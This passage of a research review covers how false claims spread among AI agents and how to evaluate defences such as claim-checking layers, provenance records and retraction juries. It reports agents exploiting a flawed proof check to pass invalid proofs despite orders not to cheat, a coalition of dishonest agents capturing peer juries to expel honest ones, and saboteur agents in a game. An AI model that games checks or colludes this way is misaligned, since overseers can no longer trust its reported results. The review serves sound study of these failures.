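Xie and colleagues built a message-tracing layer that reads every message before delivery. It splits the message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed and their sources. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender for revision, along with the conflicting evidence. If repeated revisions fail, it removes the claim.

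The layer has three modes for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The least demanding mode forwards them labelled as uncertain. The middle mode checks those from influential agents such as hubs, and the strictest checks all of them. The checks used a knowledge base that the researchers built, so they were probably easier than checks on the open web.

The three modes kept the planted error out of the final product in 89, 93 and 94 per cent of runs, and almost all of these products were usable. The most token-efficient mode used about 21,000 tokens for each usable, error-free product, and the strictest used about 58,000. When the researchers removed the strictest mode's ability to block or return messages, it kept the error out in only 3.1 per cent of runs.

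The cheapest mode's 89 per cent is an average over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. One of those ways, the bare statement, usually failed even without a defence. Excluding it lowers the average to about 86 per cent. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode stopped only 58 per cent of the errors presented as company policy.

The fitted model suggests that the layer slowed the claim's spread but did not make it die out. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and only 18 per cent of agents had accepted the claim by the end, compared with 80 per cent without a defence. But the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0, although the layer was designed to increase correction. With δ at zero, no agent in the model ever drops the claim, so it would eventually reach everyone. δ is hard to estimate from so few acceptances, but the result is a good reason to test the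 layer on longer tasks.

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, present ARGUS, a defence that corrects messages on their way between agents instead of returning them to the sender. ARGUS requires no additional training and uses the goal of the team's task to guide its reasoning as it identifies misinformation and then corrects it. In the propagation model, a successful correction lowers β because the next agent never reads the false version.

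To test ARGUS, the researchers created MisinfoTask, a benchmark of 108 realistic tasks for teams of agents, and injected misinformation in several ways. ARGUS reduced misinformation toxicity, a score for the harm done by the false information, by about 28 per cent on average, and raised the task success rate under attack by about 10 per cent. These results can't be converted into β and δ because they measure whether the defence helps a team do its work, not how many agents accepted a claim or whether they later dropped it.

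ARGUS also relies on its underlying model's existing knowledge, a limitation acknowledged in the 2025 preprint, so it couldn't settle the bridge claim without access to the register.

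## False claims that return as sources

Agents can also spread a false claim by publishing it. An agent that accepts the claim writes an article about it, a search engine indexes the article, and another agent finds it and treats it as evidence. If that agent also publishes, later searches return more apparent support. The claim spreads more slowly this way than through messages, where its spread depends on which agents read each other, but anyone who searches can find the article, even after its author has left.

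### Three turns of the bridge report

Suppose the adversary publishes its forged engineer's report and does nothing more. In the first turn, an audience agent finds the report and publishes a warning to drivers. In the second, two other agents find both texts. One publishes a traffic bulletin and the other an article about the school bus's new route. In the third, a verifier searches and finds four pages that say the bridge failed inspection.

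| Turn | Pages that report a failure | Apparent sources | Independent origins | Chance of failure if every page counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged report | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | Report, warning | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | Report, warning, bulletin, bus article | 4 | 1 | 90% |

The last column repeats the earlier calculation for independent reports, which starts from a 10 per cent chance and triples the odds with each page. Since all four pages come from one report, the chance should be no higher than 25 per cent. The register entry is still online, but a search that shows only three results may no longer include it.

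Yu and colleagues report a case of a false claim returning as a source among GPT-5.5 agents. The claim concerned an invented wristband, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. In round 1, one agent's search returned the adversary's article and two genuine pages about other wristbands. The agent answered "uncertain" because it lacked independent evidence. In round 2, all three search results repeated the claim, one written by the adversary and two by agents that had accepted it. A neighbouring agent had also endorsed the claim in a message. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

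*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether four models mistake copies for confirmation by showing them short news reports of false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of 80 claims that three of the models accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
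| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |

The last row is closest to the loop, because agents that pass on a claim usually write their own text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim when it saw three identical copies instead of one report, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. The models tested are small or older, and they had nothing to check the claims against. They accepted true claims about invented people roughly as often as false ones.

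Copying is also common without an adversary. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9 per cent to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of this copying came through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

### Why write-back made little difference in one experiment

Yu and colleagues call such publishing by deceived agents "write-back", and ran their network with and without it, using Qwen3-8B. Final acceptance was 84.4 per cent with write-back and 83.1 per cent when only the adversary could publish. It fell to 80.4 per cent when agents could publish whatever their position, which also let doubts into the search results.

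This doesn't show that the loop is harmless, because the adversary published a new article every round in all three versions and could fill the three search results by itself within three rounds. There was also little room for acceptance to rise. In a separate test without interaction, the model accepted the claim 88.1 per cent of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98 per cent when five or more were. A fairer test of write-back would let the adversary publish once and then stop.

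Published text clearly mattered in this environment. Agents that could search but not talk or remember accepted the claim 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for agents that could only talk. When Yu and colleagues silenced the adversary from round 5 but left its articles online, acceptance in the two models they tested changed by less than one percentage point by round 10. The remaining agents kept their memories and continued to publish, so it is unclear whether the adversary's articles, the agents' memories or their continued publishing sustained the claim.

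Searching again only slightly reduced how often agents recommended the invented item. After the discussion, the researchers asked agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as wristbands. GPT-5.5 included the invented item in 35.5 per cent of answers based on what it had already seen, and in 30.1 per cent after searching again.

### More articles contain the claim, fewer endorse it

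In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) compared returning articles with outside material that took up the same space. The experiment used twelve facts, each with a false alternative. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version moves it to Houston. Four models wrote short articles for a general audience, with two writers per round for five rounds. No writer had instructions to deceive.

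Each writer received twelve items. Six gave the false account, two gave the true one, and two provided shared context. From round three onwards, the remaining two were the two articles from the previous round in one branch of the experiment, and outside texts in the other. Three quarters of the outside texts gave the false account. Each branch produced 96 articles in the final round.

| The false claim is… | Outside texts | Returned articles | Difference in points (95% interval) |
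|---|---|---|---|
| Present in full | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Present and not rejected | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorsed | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Explicitly rejected | 15 | 18 | +3.1 (−3.1 to 10.4) |

Only the rise in presence is clearly more than chance. The fall in endorsement is uncertain, although a second model labelled the same articles and also found a fall, from 19 to 9. The rise in presence was concentrated in one model, Kimi-K2.6, which produced six of the seven additional articles. The interval accounts for variation between facts but not between models.

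The Houston example shows that the two measures can change in opposite directions. With outside texts, six of eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. With returned articles, all eight mentioned it and none endorsed it. One article from an earlier round said that most community posts placed the event in Houston and others in Washington. The sentence is cautious, but it gives the next writer the full false claim and makes it sound popular.

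An evaluation therefore needs separate scores for whether the claim is present, what position the text takes on it, and whether later writers reuse it. Measuring only endorsement would make the Houston articles look like an improvement. Measuring only presence would count a careful debunking as contamination. Liu's main score combines the two, where P is 1 if the complete claim appears and R is 1 if the article explicitly rejects it:

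U = P × (1 − R)

U still can't show whether an article influences the next one. To test that, Liu replaced the false detail in returned articles with something vague, such as "in one location", and had two models write the next articles from the edited and unedited versions. With the detail left in, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it, and 36 did in a second set. With the detail removed, 36 did in both sets.

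This result is not very surprising, because six outside items still gave the false account and fewer than half of the returned articles were suitable for editing. The test shows that cleaning up some of the returned articles does little while the original source is still active. Finding out whether returned articles can sustain a claim by themselves would require a test in which the outside items stop.

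### When synthetic pages fill the search results

Liu's writers received their material automatically, but a web page has to rank well in search results before anyone reads it. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, studied this ranking step with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with reference answers. For each question, they collected ten web pages through Google, then had GPT-5-nano write two sets of pages.

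One set consisted of polished articles, like those on content farms, that combined material from the original pages. The other began as clickbait written without the originals, and the model then replaced facts in it with plausible errors. A stronger model judged 51.7 per cent of the original pages correct, 66.8 per cent of the polished ones and 38.4 per cent of the misleading ones. The researchers tested each set separately, adding one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two thirds of the pages were synthetic. The table shows the results with BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query.

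| Pages available per question | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 original | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 10 original, 20 polished | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| 10 original, 20 misleading | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |

Most of the ten results were now polished rewrites of the same few originals, so an error in one original could turn up in several results that look independent. Accuracy barely changed, and anyone who monitored only the answers would have missed the shift.

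The misleading pages ranked much lower when a language model replaced BM25 as the ranker, making up less than 0.1 per cent of the top ten. Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent, which Yu, Kim and Kim take as a sign of harm, but the drop may be mostly noise. With the language model as ranker, accuracy varied between 66.6 and 69.0 per cent across the reported rounds, even though the answering model saw almost no misleading pages.

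The experiment shows how search results change as synthetic pages accumulate, but it doesn't include a feedback loop. The researchers prepared all the pages in advance and never added the system's answers to them.

### Models that cite their own articles

In *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), models' answers become new pages. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents. Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, had models answer each question ten times per round, turned answers into online articles, and put these among the sources for the next round. They ran 1,528 simulations with GPT, Gemini and Claude models on questions such as which video games are the best of all time.

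The answers collapsed in 1,216 of the simulations (79.6 per cent), meaning that all ten named the same things or, for questions that don't ask for a list, paraphrased one another. In one set of 101 questions, the answers to 3 per cent had collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles, 22.8 per cent after one such article replaced an original source, and 28.7 per cent after its own articles replaced every source. The researchers report no collapse in a control without the model's own articles.

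Models cited their own articles 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for other AI-written sources and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. Quality explains only part of this difference. Among sources that received top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, models still cited their own 38.2 per cent of the time and the originals 13.3 per cent. Druck and Smith couldn't tell whether the models favoured these articles for their style or because the articles agreed with what the models would have answered anyway.

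A loss of diversity in agents' answers is different from acceptance of a false claim. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers about the best video games and in none of the last, but neither set of answers is false. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions, where identical answers can be a good sign. If every agent correctly reports that the bridge passed inspection, their answers have no diversity, but none of them has accepted the false claim. Agents could also give many different accounts of why the bridge failed, all of them false.

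The preference could still help a false claim spread. If the audience agents and the verifier run on the same model, the verifier may give too much weight to articles by agents that were deceived. The researchers didn't test this, but an evaluation could do so by running the verifier on a different model from the audience.

### The feedback multiplier

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model an even slower loop, in which AI systems retrain on information from a society that has been reading their output. The model follows the average error in society, e, and the error in the AI's output, q:

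e(next) = m × e + b × q

q(next) = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

m = (1 − δ) × (1 − μ) × α

b = (1 − δ) × μ × (1 − κ)

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how much errors grow as people pass them on. Checking or forgetting removes a share δ of all errors, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before anyone reads them. The weight of the AI's earlier training data is γ.

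If the AI's error stayed fixed and m were below 1, society's error would settle at b ÷ (1 − m) times the AI's. This ratio is the multiplier of the whole loop, and it exceeds 1 exactly when m + b does. Both errors keep growing when the multiplier is above 1, because the AI retrains on information worse than its own output, and they die out if it is below 1. The retraining weight γ affects only how fast the errors grow or shrink.

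For example, with α = 1.2, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and no filter, m is 0.756 and b is 0.27, so the multiplier is about 1.11 and errors grow. A filter that removes 20 per cent of the AI's errors lowers the multiplier to about 0.89.

The result depends mainly on α. Without a filter,

m + b = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ]

If errors would die out in a society without AI, then α × (1 − δ) is below 1, and the sum is also below 1 however much people rely on AI. In this model, AI feedback can therefore prolong errors but can't make a stable society unstable. When α is above 1, relying more on AI helps, because it replaces conversations that amplify errors. Raising μ from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example lowers the sum from 1.03 to 0.97. By Bos and Bosi's own condition, a society that is stable without AI needs no filter, although they conclude that it needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI.

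The model also assumes that the AI learns from the average of everything in circulation, with no preference for reliable material. Its equations are approximations for small errors, so they can't describe how far a large error would grow. They also describe retraining, whereas an agent that searches reads whatever ranks highest. In the experiment by Yu, Kim and Kim, polished pages made up 67 per cent of the collection but 81 per cent of the top results, so a version of the model for search would need to include ranking.

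### Building the loop into a test

The basic requirement is a writable corpus, a collection of documents that agents can search and add to. The software should give each document an identifier and record its author, its round, and what the author had read and cited. Evaluators can then count independent origins by following these records back to the first document. An agent that opens the bridge register and reports its contents adds a new origin.

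Keeping these records from the start is important because they are hard to reconstruct later. Metales and colleagues used a text-matching detector that recognised 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81 to 91 per cent of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports, but it recognised only 17 per cent of real news articles that shared a source.

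*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests also recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. Few existing tests do this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works, found no benchmark in its catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

The corpus also needs dated snapshots. At the end of each round, the software saves a copy, and all agents search that copy in the next round. Otherwise, an agent that runs first could influence the others within the same round. Researchers can also give the snapshot from round 1, 5 or 10 to new agents with no memory of the discussion, to test how persuasive the documents are by themselves.

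In the control corpus, agents write articles as usual but the search engine never indexes them. The adversary's documents must be identical in both versions of the corpus, and the adversary should stop publishing early. Because the control corpus will contain fewer documents, a second control can replace each agent's article with an unrelated text of the same length. A third can replace it with an exact copy of the forged report, to test whether rewording makes the claim more convincing than exact repetition does. Evaluators should run the same conditions with true claims, since write-back can spread those too.

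Agents should see the title, website and date that any reader would see, but not the experimenters' record of where a document came from. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims fell from 76 per cent to zero. The model also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it apparently took the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a stated source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms the source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of visible source names by comparing them with a paraphrase that leaves the source out.

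Provenance records can also support a defence in which agents see no labels. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave the model phi4 only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. It then accepted 33 per cent of copied lies, down from 57 per cent, and 50 per cent of true claims, down from 51 per cent. The method did not help against reworded copies when the detector relied on matching text.

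With these records, researchers can plot apparent sources, independent origins and acceptance for every round. Write-back is the likely cause if acceptance rises with the number of apparent sources, the number of origins stays at one, and there is no such rise in the control corpus. If acceptance rises just as much in the control corpus, the claim is spreading through messages, memory or the adversary's own documents.

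## Removing a false result: checkers with and without power to enforce

Detecting a false result means identifying it correctly and telling the other agents, while removing it means they can no longer find it and build on it. A verifier may trace four web pages about a bridge back to one forged report, but other agents will keep finding those pages until someone takes them down. A group can be good at detection and have no means of removal, so an evaluation needs to measure the two separately.

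| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share detected | False results that at least one agent correctly flags ÷ all false results |
| Time to detection | Time from a false result's publication to its first correct flag |
| Share retracted | False results withdrawn ÷ all false results |
| Reuse after retraction | New results that rely on a withdrawn one ÷ all new results since the withdrawal |
| Wrongful removal | True results withdrawn ÷ all true results |

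Suppose a shared library holds 80 true reports and 20 false ones. Agents flag 18 of the false reports, but the library withdraws only 12 of them, along with 4 true reports. The share detected is 90 per cent, the share retracted is 60 per cent and wrongful removal is 5 per cent.

Time to detection covers only detected false results, so a checker that immediately catches a few obvious forgeries and misses the rest will look very fast.

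### One hundred agents and a flawed check

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a large group of agents in which false results were detected but not removed. According to tbreak, a technology news site, all 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, though each had its own mathematical persona. They had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The statements ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems.

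The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. Whenever a proof passed an automatic check, the software added it to the library. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect and reject any attempt to get around the check.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had solved 37 problems with valid proofs in just under an hour when one of them discovered a flaw in the check. Within 27 minutes, the check had accepted invalid proofs for the remaining 34 problems, or 48 per cent of the total. Much of the spread happened through the library, where agents searching for good techniques found the invalid proofs and learned to produce more.

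Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that 9 per cent of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and another 5 per cent refused at first but later joined in. A further 24 per cent, whom the study calls whistleblowers, refused to cheat and protested. The other 62 per cent never noticed and kept working on real proofs while the problems disappeared.

The agents that changed their minds had seen invalid proofs enter the library without any penalty. One of them concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The task's rules added pressure, since each problem closed permanently once any agent submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to a cheat. Leaving false results in place misled readers and also showed the other agents that cheating worked.

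Nobody had instructed the whistleblowers to police the others. One audited the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, filed formal complaints and stopped work in protest. Another reproduced the flaw privately, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several proposed technical repairs. The whistleblowers' complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over, and Clark reports that they had no way to dispute a result, remove it from the library or penalise its author. The group detected the fraud, but the share of false results retracted was zero.

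### What an unplanned observation can show

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They mean that enough agents objected to the cheating, but the environment gave them no way to act on their objections. This explanation is plausible, but the run can't establish it. The researchers had set out to watch agents collaborate, so they didn't include a matching group that could remove proofs.

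The speed at which invalid proofs arrived could explain the failure just as well. One arrived every 48 seconds on average, so a checker that took ten minutes to audit a proof would have found about a dozen more waiting. Even with the power to delete proofs, the whistleblowers might have been too late to save the problem pool, although they could still have cleaned up the library. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but repeating one set-up can't show which part of it caused the behaviour.

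It is also unclear whether agents in general are as inattentive as the 62 per cent who noticed nothing. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes groups of coding agents that usually inspected the relevant code or test themselves before endorsing a peer's diagnosis. In one group, two agents separately verified a contradiction that a third had found. These runs contained no planted false claims from peers, so they show that the agents usually checked, but not how often checking catches a lie. The mathematicians were also racing one another for problems, which gave them little reason to read other agents' proofs.

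### Giving agents the power to retract

A later DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, supplied the missing comparison on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again had 100 agents work on 71 conjectures in Lean 4, but most of the agents now ran on two newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations in 37 conditions, some with tools for retracting proofs and punishing their authors and some without.

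| | Without governance tools | With governance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent proofs | 44 to 50% of all proofs | All retracted |
| Offending agents | No means of sanctioning them | All expelled |
| Honest agents | Not applicable | None sanctioned |

The agents in these runs also had no specific instruction to monitor one another. The 44 to 50 per cent figure is very close to the 48 per cent of problems that invalid proofs took in the earlier run. Using newer models evidently wasn't enough to fix the problem, which makes the first paper's explanation much more convincing.

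The perfect scores need some caution because more than 200 simulations in 37 conditions is an average of only five or six per condition. If a condition succeeds in all of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Pooling similar conditions gives a much tighter limit, but only for failures that those conditions have in common. The comparison EconoTimes reports is also between having governance tools and having none, so it can't separate the effect of retracting false proofs already in the library from the effect of expelling the agents that submitted them, which prevents those agents from adding more.

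An evaluation could separate detection from removal by letting checkers flag results in every condition and changing only what a flag does. A flag might do nothing, withdraw the result, or withdraw the result and suspend its author. The agents should see the same options in every condition until the first flag takes effect, because agents that know their flags have no effect may stop looking for errors, which would lower detection as well as removal.

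### How a bloc of agents captures a jury

In the later study, juries of agents decided on sanctions, and this was the weak point. A coordinated bloc of dishonest agents that made up about half the population could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents, the ones most likely to object to false results.

A calculation shows why the danger appears at around half. Suppose the software draws nine jurors at random from a large population, honest jurors always vote correctly, and members of the bloc always vote for their own side. EconoTimes doesn't give the size of DeepMind's juries or their voting rule, so the figures below are only illustrative.

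| Bloc's share of agents | Bloc controls a simple majority (5 of 9) | Bloc can expel an honest agent if 6 votes are needed | Bloc can protect its own member if 6 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 40% | 27% | 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 73% | 48% | 90% |

Requiring six votes protects honest agents from expulsion but makes it much easier for the bloc to shield a cheat, because four votes can then block a conviction. The better rule depends on whether wrongful removal or a surviving falsehood does more harm. Enlarging the jury weakens a small bloc but strengthens a large one. With 15 jurors and a simple majority, a bloc of 30 per cent wins 5 per cent of cases instead of 10, while a bloc of 60 per cent wins 79 per cent instead of 73.

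Expulsions also change the make-up of the next jury. If a dishonest bloc of 50 agents expels 10 of the 50 honest agents, its share of the population rises from 50 to 56 per cent, and it becomes more likely to win the next case. If the bloc starts with less than half the population, the same process works against it, provided both sides bring accusations equally often. Half is therefore a tipping point in this simple model, and an evaluation should track the population's membership over time as well as the verdicts.

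DeepMind found that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than juries of peers. This makes sense if the bloc can't increase its share of the jury by growing as a share of the population.

An adversary might still be able to influence a separate jury. A fair test of a police jury would therefore let the adversary try to bribe, persuade or impersonate its members. Otherwise the test shows only that the adversary can't outvote the jury.

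Juries could also convict innocent agents without any bloc, if suspicion runs high enough. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, 12 agents built a computer game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day to learn whether it was a saboteur. Saboteurs tried to add references to eggs to the game without getting caught. DeepSeek "went entirely paranoid". Even a unanimity rule would not protect an innocent agent if all the jurors misread the same evidence.

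### What changes when nobody can prove the answer

An honest juror in the DeepMind studies could settle a dispute by running a sound checker on the proof, without trusting the accuser or the accused. Jurors who did this would all reach the same verdict. On most factual claims, honest jurors make mistakes and disagree, which makes a jury easier to capture.

If the bloc's share is c and an honest juror is right with probability a, a randomly chosen juror votes correctly with probability (1 − c) × a. The jury is right more often than wrong only while this exceeds one half, so the tipping point is

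c = 1 − 1 ÷ (2a)

The tipping point is 50 per cent when honest jurors are always right, 37.5 per cent when they are right 80 per cent of the time, and about 17 per cent when they are right 60 per cent of the time. With a bloc of 30 per cent, a jury of nine reaches the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time if honest jurors are always right, but only 64 per cent if they are right 80 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that honest jurors err independently. If they all run on the same model and misread the same document, adding more of them will help very little.

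DeepMind's threshold of about half is therefore probably optimistic for ordinary claims, as is the finding that no honest agent was sanctioned. A careful jury might withdraw an engineer's true report as a forgery because the bridge register is out of date. A jury that can read only the report and the register can't establish which is right, just as the observers in the turnip experiment couldn't, so the sensible verdict is that the matter is open.

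A jury that judges factual claims should therefore be able to keep a report, withdraw it or mark it as disputed. A disputed report stays visible with the objection attached, and the jury can reconsider it when the authority updates its register. Agents may keep relying on the report, though, so the evaluation also has to measure the reuse of disputed results. Expulsion is harder to justify, because an agent that repeats a falsehood may have believed a good forgery. Paglieri and colleagues themselves recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences.

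Removal is also less complete outside mathematics. If someone withdraws a theorem from a Lean library, every proof that depends on it stops passing the check, so the software can find them all. Withdrawing the forged engineer's report does not change the article about the school bus's new route, which may not mention the report. In the first DeepMind run, agents also copied what they had learned from invalid proofs into their own reference files, and deleting the library entries would not have removed those copies. As the removal of adversaries from networks showed, a claim can survive correction in agents' memories and conversations, so agents may still reuse false claims often even when a high share of them has been retracted.

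Experimenters can score the removal of false results only if they know which results are false, even when the agents can't prove it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes testing groups of research agents with manuscripts that contain known errors, tasks with independently verifiable solutions, and investigations that outsiders can replicate. The same approach works for reports about an invented bridge. Experimenters can plant false reports among true ones, including some true reports that contradict an outdated register, and let new evidence appear after the jury has ruled. They can also count how many wrongly withdrawn reports the agents restore, which matters a great deal for a warning about a bridge, though little for a proof.

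## Simulated publics and how far they resemble people

In most of the experiments so far, AI agents are the systems under test, and whether they accept a planted claim matters because people rely on such agents. In a simulated public, researchers instead use agents to predict how people would react to a rumour or a fact-check. This requires evidence that the agents respond as people do. If a verifier convinces four audience agents that a bridge is safe, the result is some evidence of how software that plans bus routes would respond, but commuters might still not believe the verifier.

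### Fact-checking in a simulated social network

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulates a social network whose users are language-model agents. Each agent has a memory and a persona (age, job, political views and so on), and follows some of the others. It reads a feed of news posts and can like, share, comment on, flag or ignore them. Runs started with 50 agents and lasted 40 steps. About one post in ten was a false story identified by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and the rest came from major news outlets.

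The researchers compared four conditions. In one, nobody checked the posts. In the third-party condition, a separate language model reviewed a few posts per step, prioritising popular and flagged ones, and removed those it judged false with at least 90 per cent confidence. The community condition worked like Community Notes on X, with agents writing and rating the notes. The hybrid condition combined the two and lowered the removal threshold to 70 per cent for posts with notes.

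The likes, shares and comments per post below are calculated from the published totals. The third-party figures are for a checker that reviewed five posts per step without web search.

| Agents' model | Posts | No checking | Third-party | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | True | 0.8 | 17.1 | 2.6 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | False | 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | True | 3.0 | 40.7 | 4.0 | 43.1 |
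| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | False | 0.9 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | True | 17.1 | 38.3 | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | False | 3.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 9.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fact-checking suppresses misinformation and increases engagement with true news. Their figures support the claim about true news much better than the claim about misinformation. Under third-party checking, engagement with false posts rose in all three models, by a factor of 5 to 35. With GPT-4o, hybrid checking multiplied engagement with true and false posts by about the same amount, so true posts got 3.2 times as much engagement as false ones with or without it. Only the Claude agents engaged less with false posts under hybrid checking.

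Most of this engagement consists of comments, which may be critical, so it doesn't measure acceptance. But the number of times GPT-4o agents shared false posts also rose, from 2 without checking to 7 under hybrid checking and 31 under third-party checking.

It is also unclear whether the checking caused the rise in engagement. In the third-party condition with Claude agents, the checker correctly identified none of the false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose almost fourteenfold. When checking was on, the software also instructed the agents to pay more attention to possible misinformation. A run with that instruction but no checker would separate the two effects.

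The checkers made many mistakes. When the third-party checker for the GPT-4o agents had web search and reviewed five posts per step, it caught every false post, but only 22 per cent of the posts it labelled false were false. When it reviewed ten posts per step, that figure rose to 51 per cent, but it caught 90 per cent of the false posts.

### Why false news did not outrun true news

Agents engaged more with true posts than with false ones in every condition. In the best-known result on people, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that false news spread faster and further than true news on Twitter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because agents pass over posts they aren't confident about, and because companies train commercial models to avoid spreading harmful or doubtful content.

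Both explanations are plausible, but the choice of posts could also have contributed. The researchers favoured popular, non-political articles when collecting true news, so agents may have preferred the subjects of the true posts. Total engagement also doesn't measure how fast or how far posts spread. The GPT-4o agents shared posts only 86 times in the whole run without checking, which left very little spread to measure.

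To compare their agents with people, the researchers surveyed 204 participants, created an agent with a matching persona for each, and showed both the same 30 posts. People gave about 2.2 more likes per post and agents wrote about 1.9 more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant. People also shared slightly more, and that difference was barely significant.

This support is limited because the tests pooled true and false posts, and only a tenth were false. Agents could have matched people's overall activity while reacting quite differently to false news. When the researchers split the participants into 52 demographic groups, 14 differed significantly from their agents in likes, shares or comments. Chance alone would produce about seven such groups if the three tests were independent.

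### Believing, sharing and knowing other people

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) examined whether simulated people are gullible for the same reasons as real people. They used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, with 1,571 participants in total. Participants had rated how much they believed false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. The surveys also covered demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people participants discussed things with. The researchers gave language models each participant's profile and asked them the same questions.

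The simulated answers correlated moderately with the real ones, but the relationships among the simulated answers were wrong. People often share things they don't believe, to amuse friends or signal loyalty to a group. The rank correlation between belief and sharing, where 1 means the two put respondents in the same order, was between 0.34 and 0.61 for people and between 0.75 and 0.96 for the models with the standard prompt.

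Simulated people were also far too predictable. Their full profiles explained 58 to 87 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 4 to 23 per cent for real people. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because Choi and colleagues first averaged the answers of all the models, and an average contains less random variation than one person's answer.

The models also ignored personal networks, which averaging can't explain as easily. Removing information about participants' discussion partners made predictions noticeably worse in the human data but made little or no difference in the simulated data, where attitudes such as trust in science carried too much weight. The models' written reasoning and a sample of public training data often linked misinformation to these attitudes, which suggests a cause but doesn't establish one. If agents take so little account of who their friends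 are, that is a serious problem for simulations of how rumours pass between friends.

### When agents are better than people at the task

Agents that judge claims well can be poor stand-ins for people. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, repeated an experiment in which 200 people rated the truth of political and social statements. They used 50 agents whose personas matched the make-up of the human crowd. Ten agents judged each of 70 statements. Each agent chose one web page as evidence, read a summary of it and rated the statement, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings.

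| Crowd | Correct, true or false | Correct on a six-level scale | Agreement within the crowd (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 of 70 | 41 of 70 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 0.85 |
| People | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.15 |

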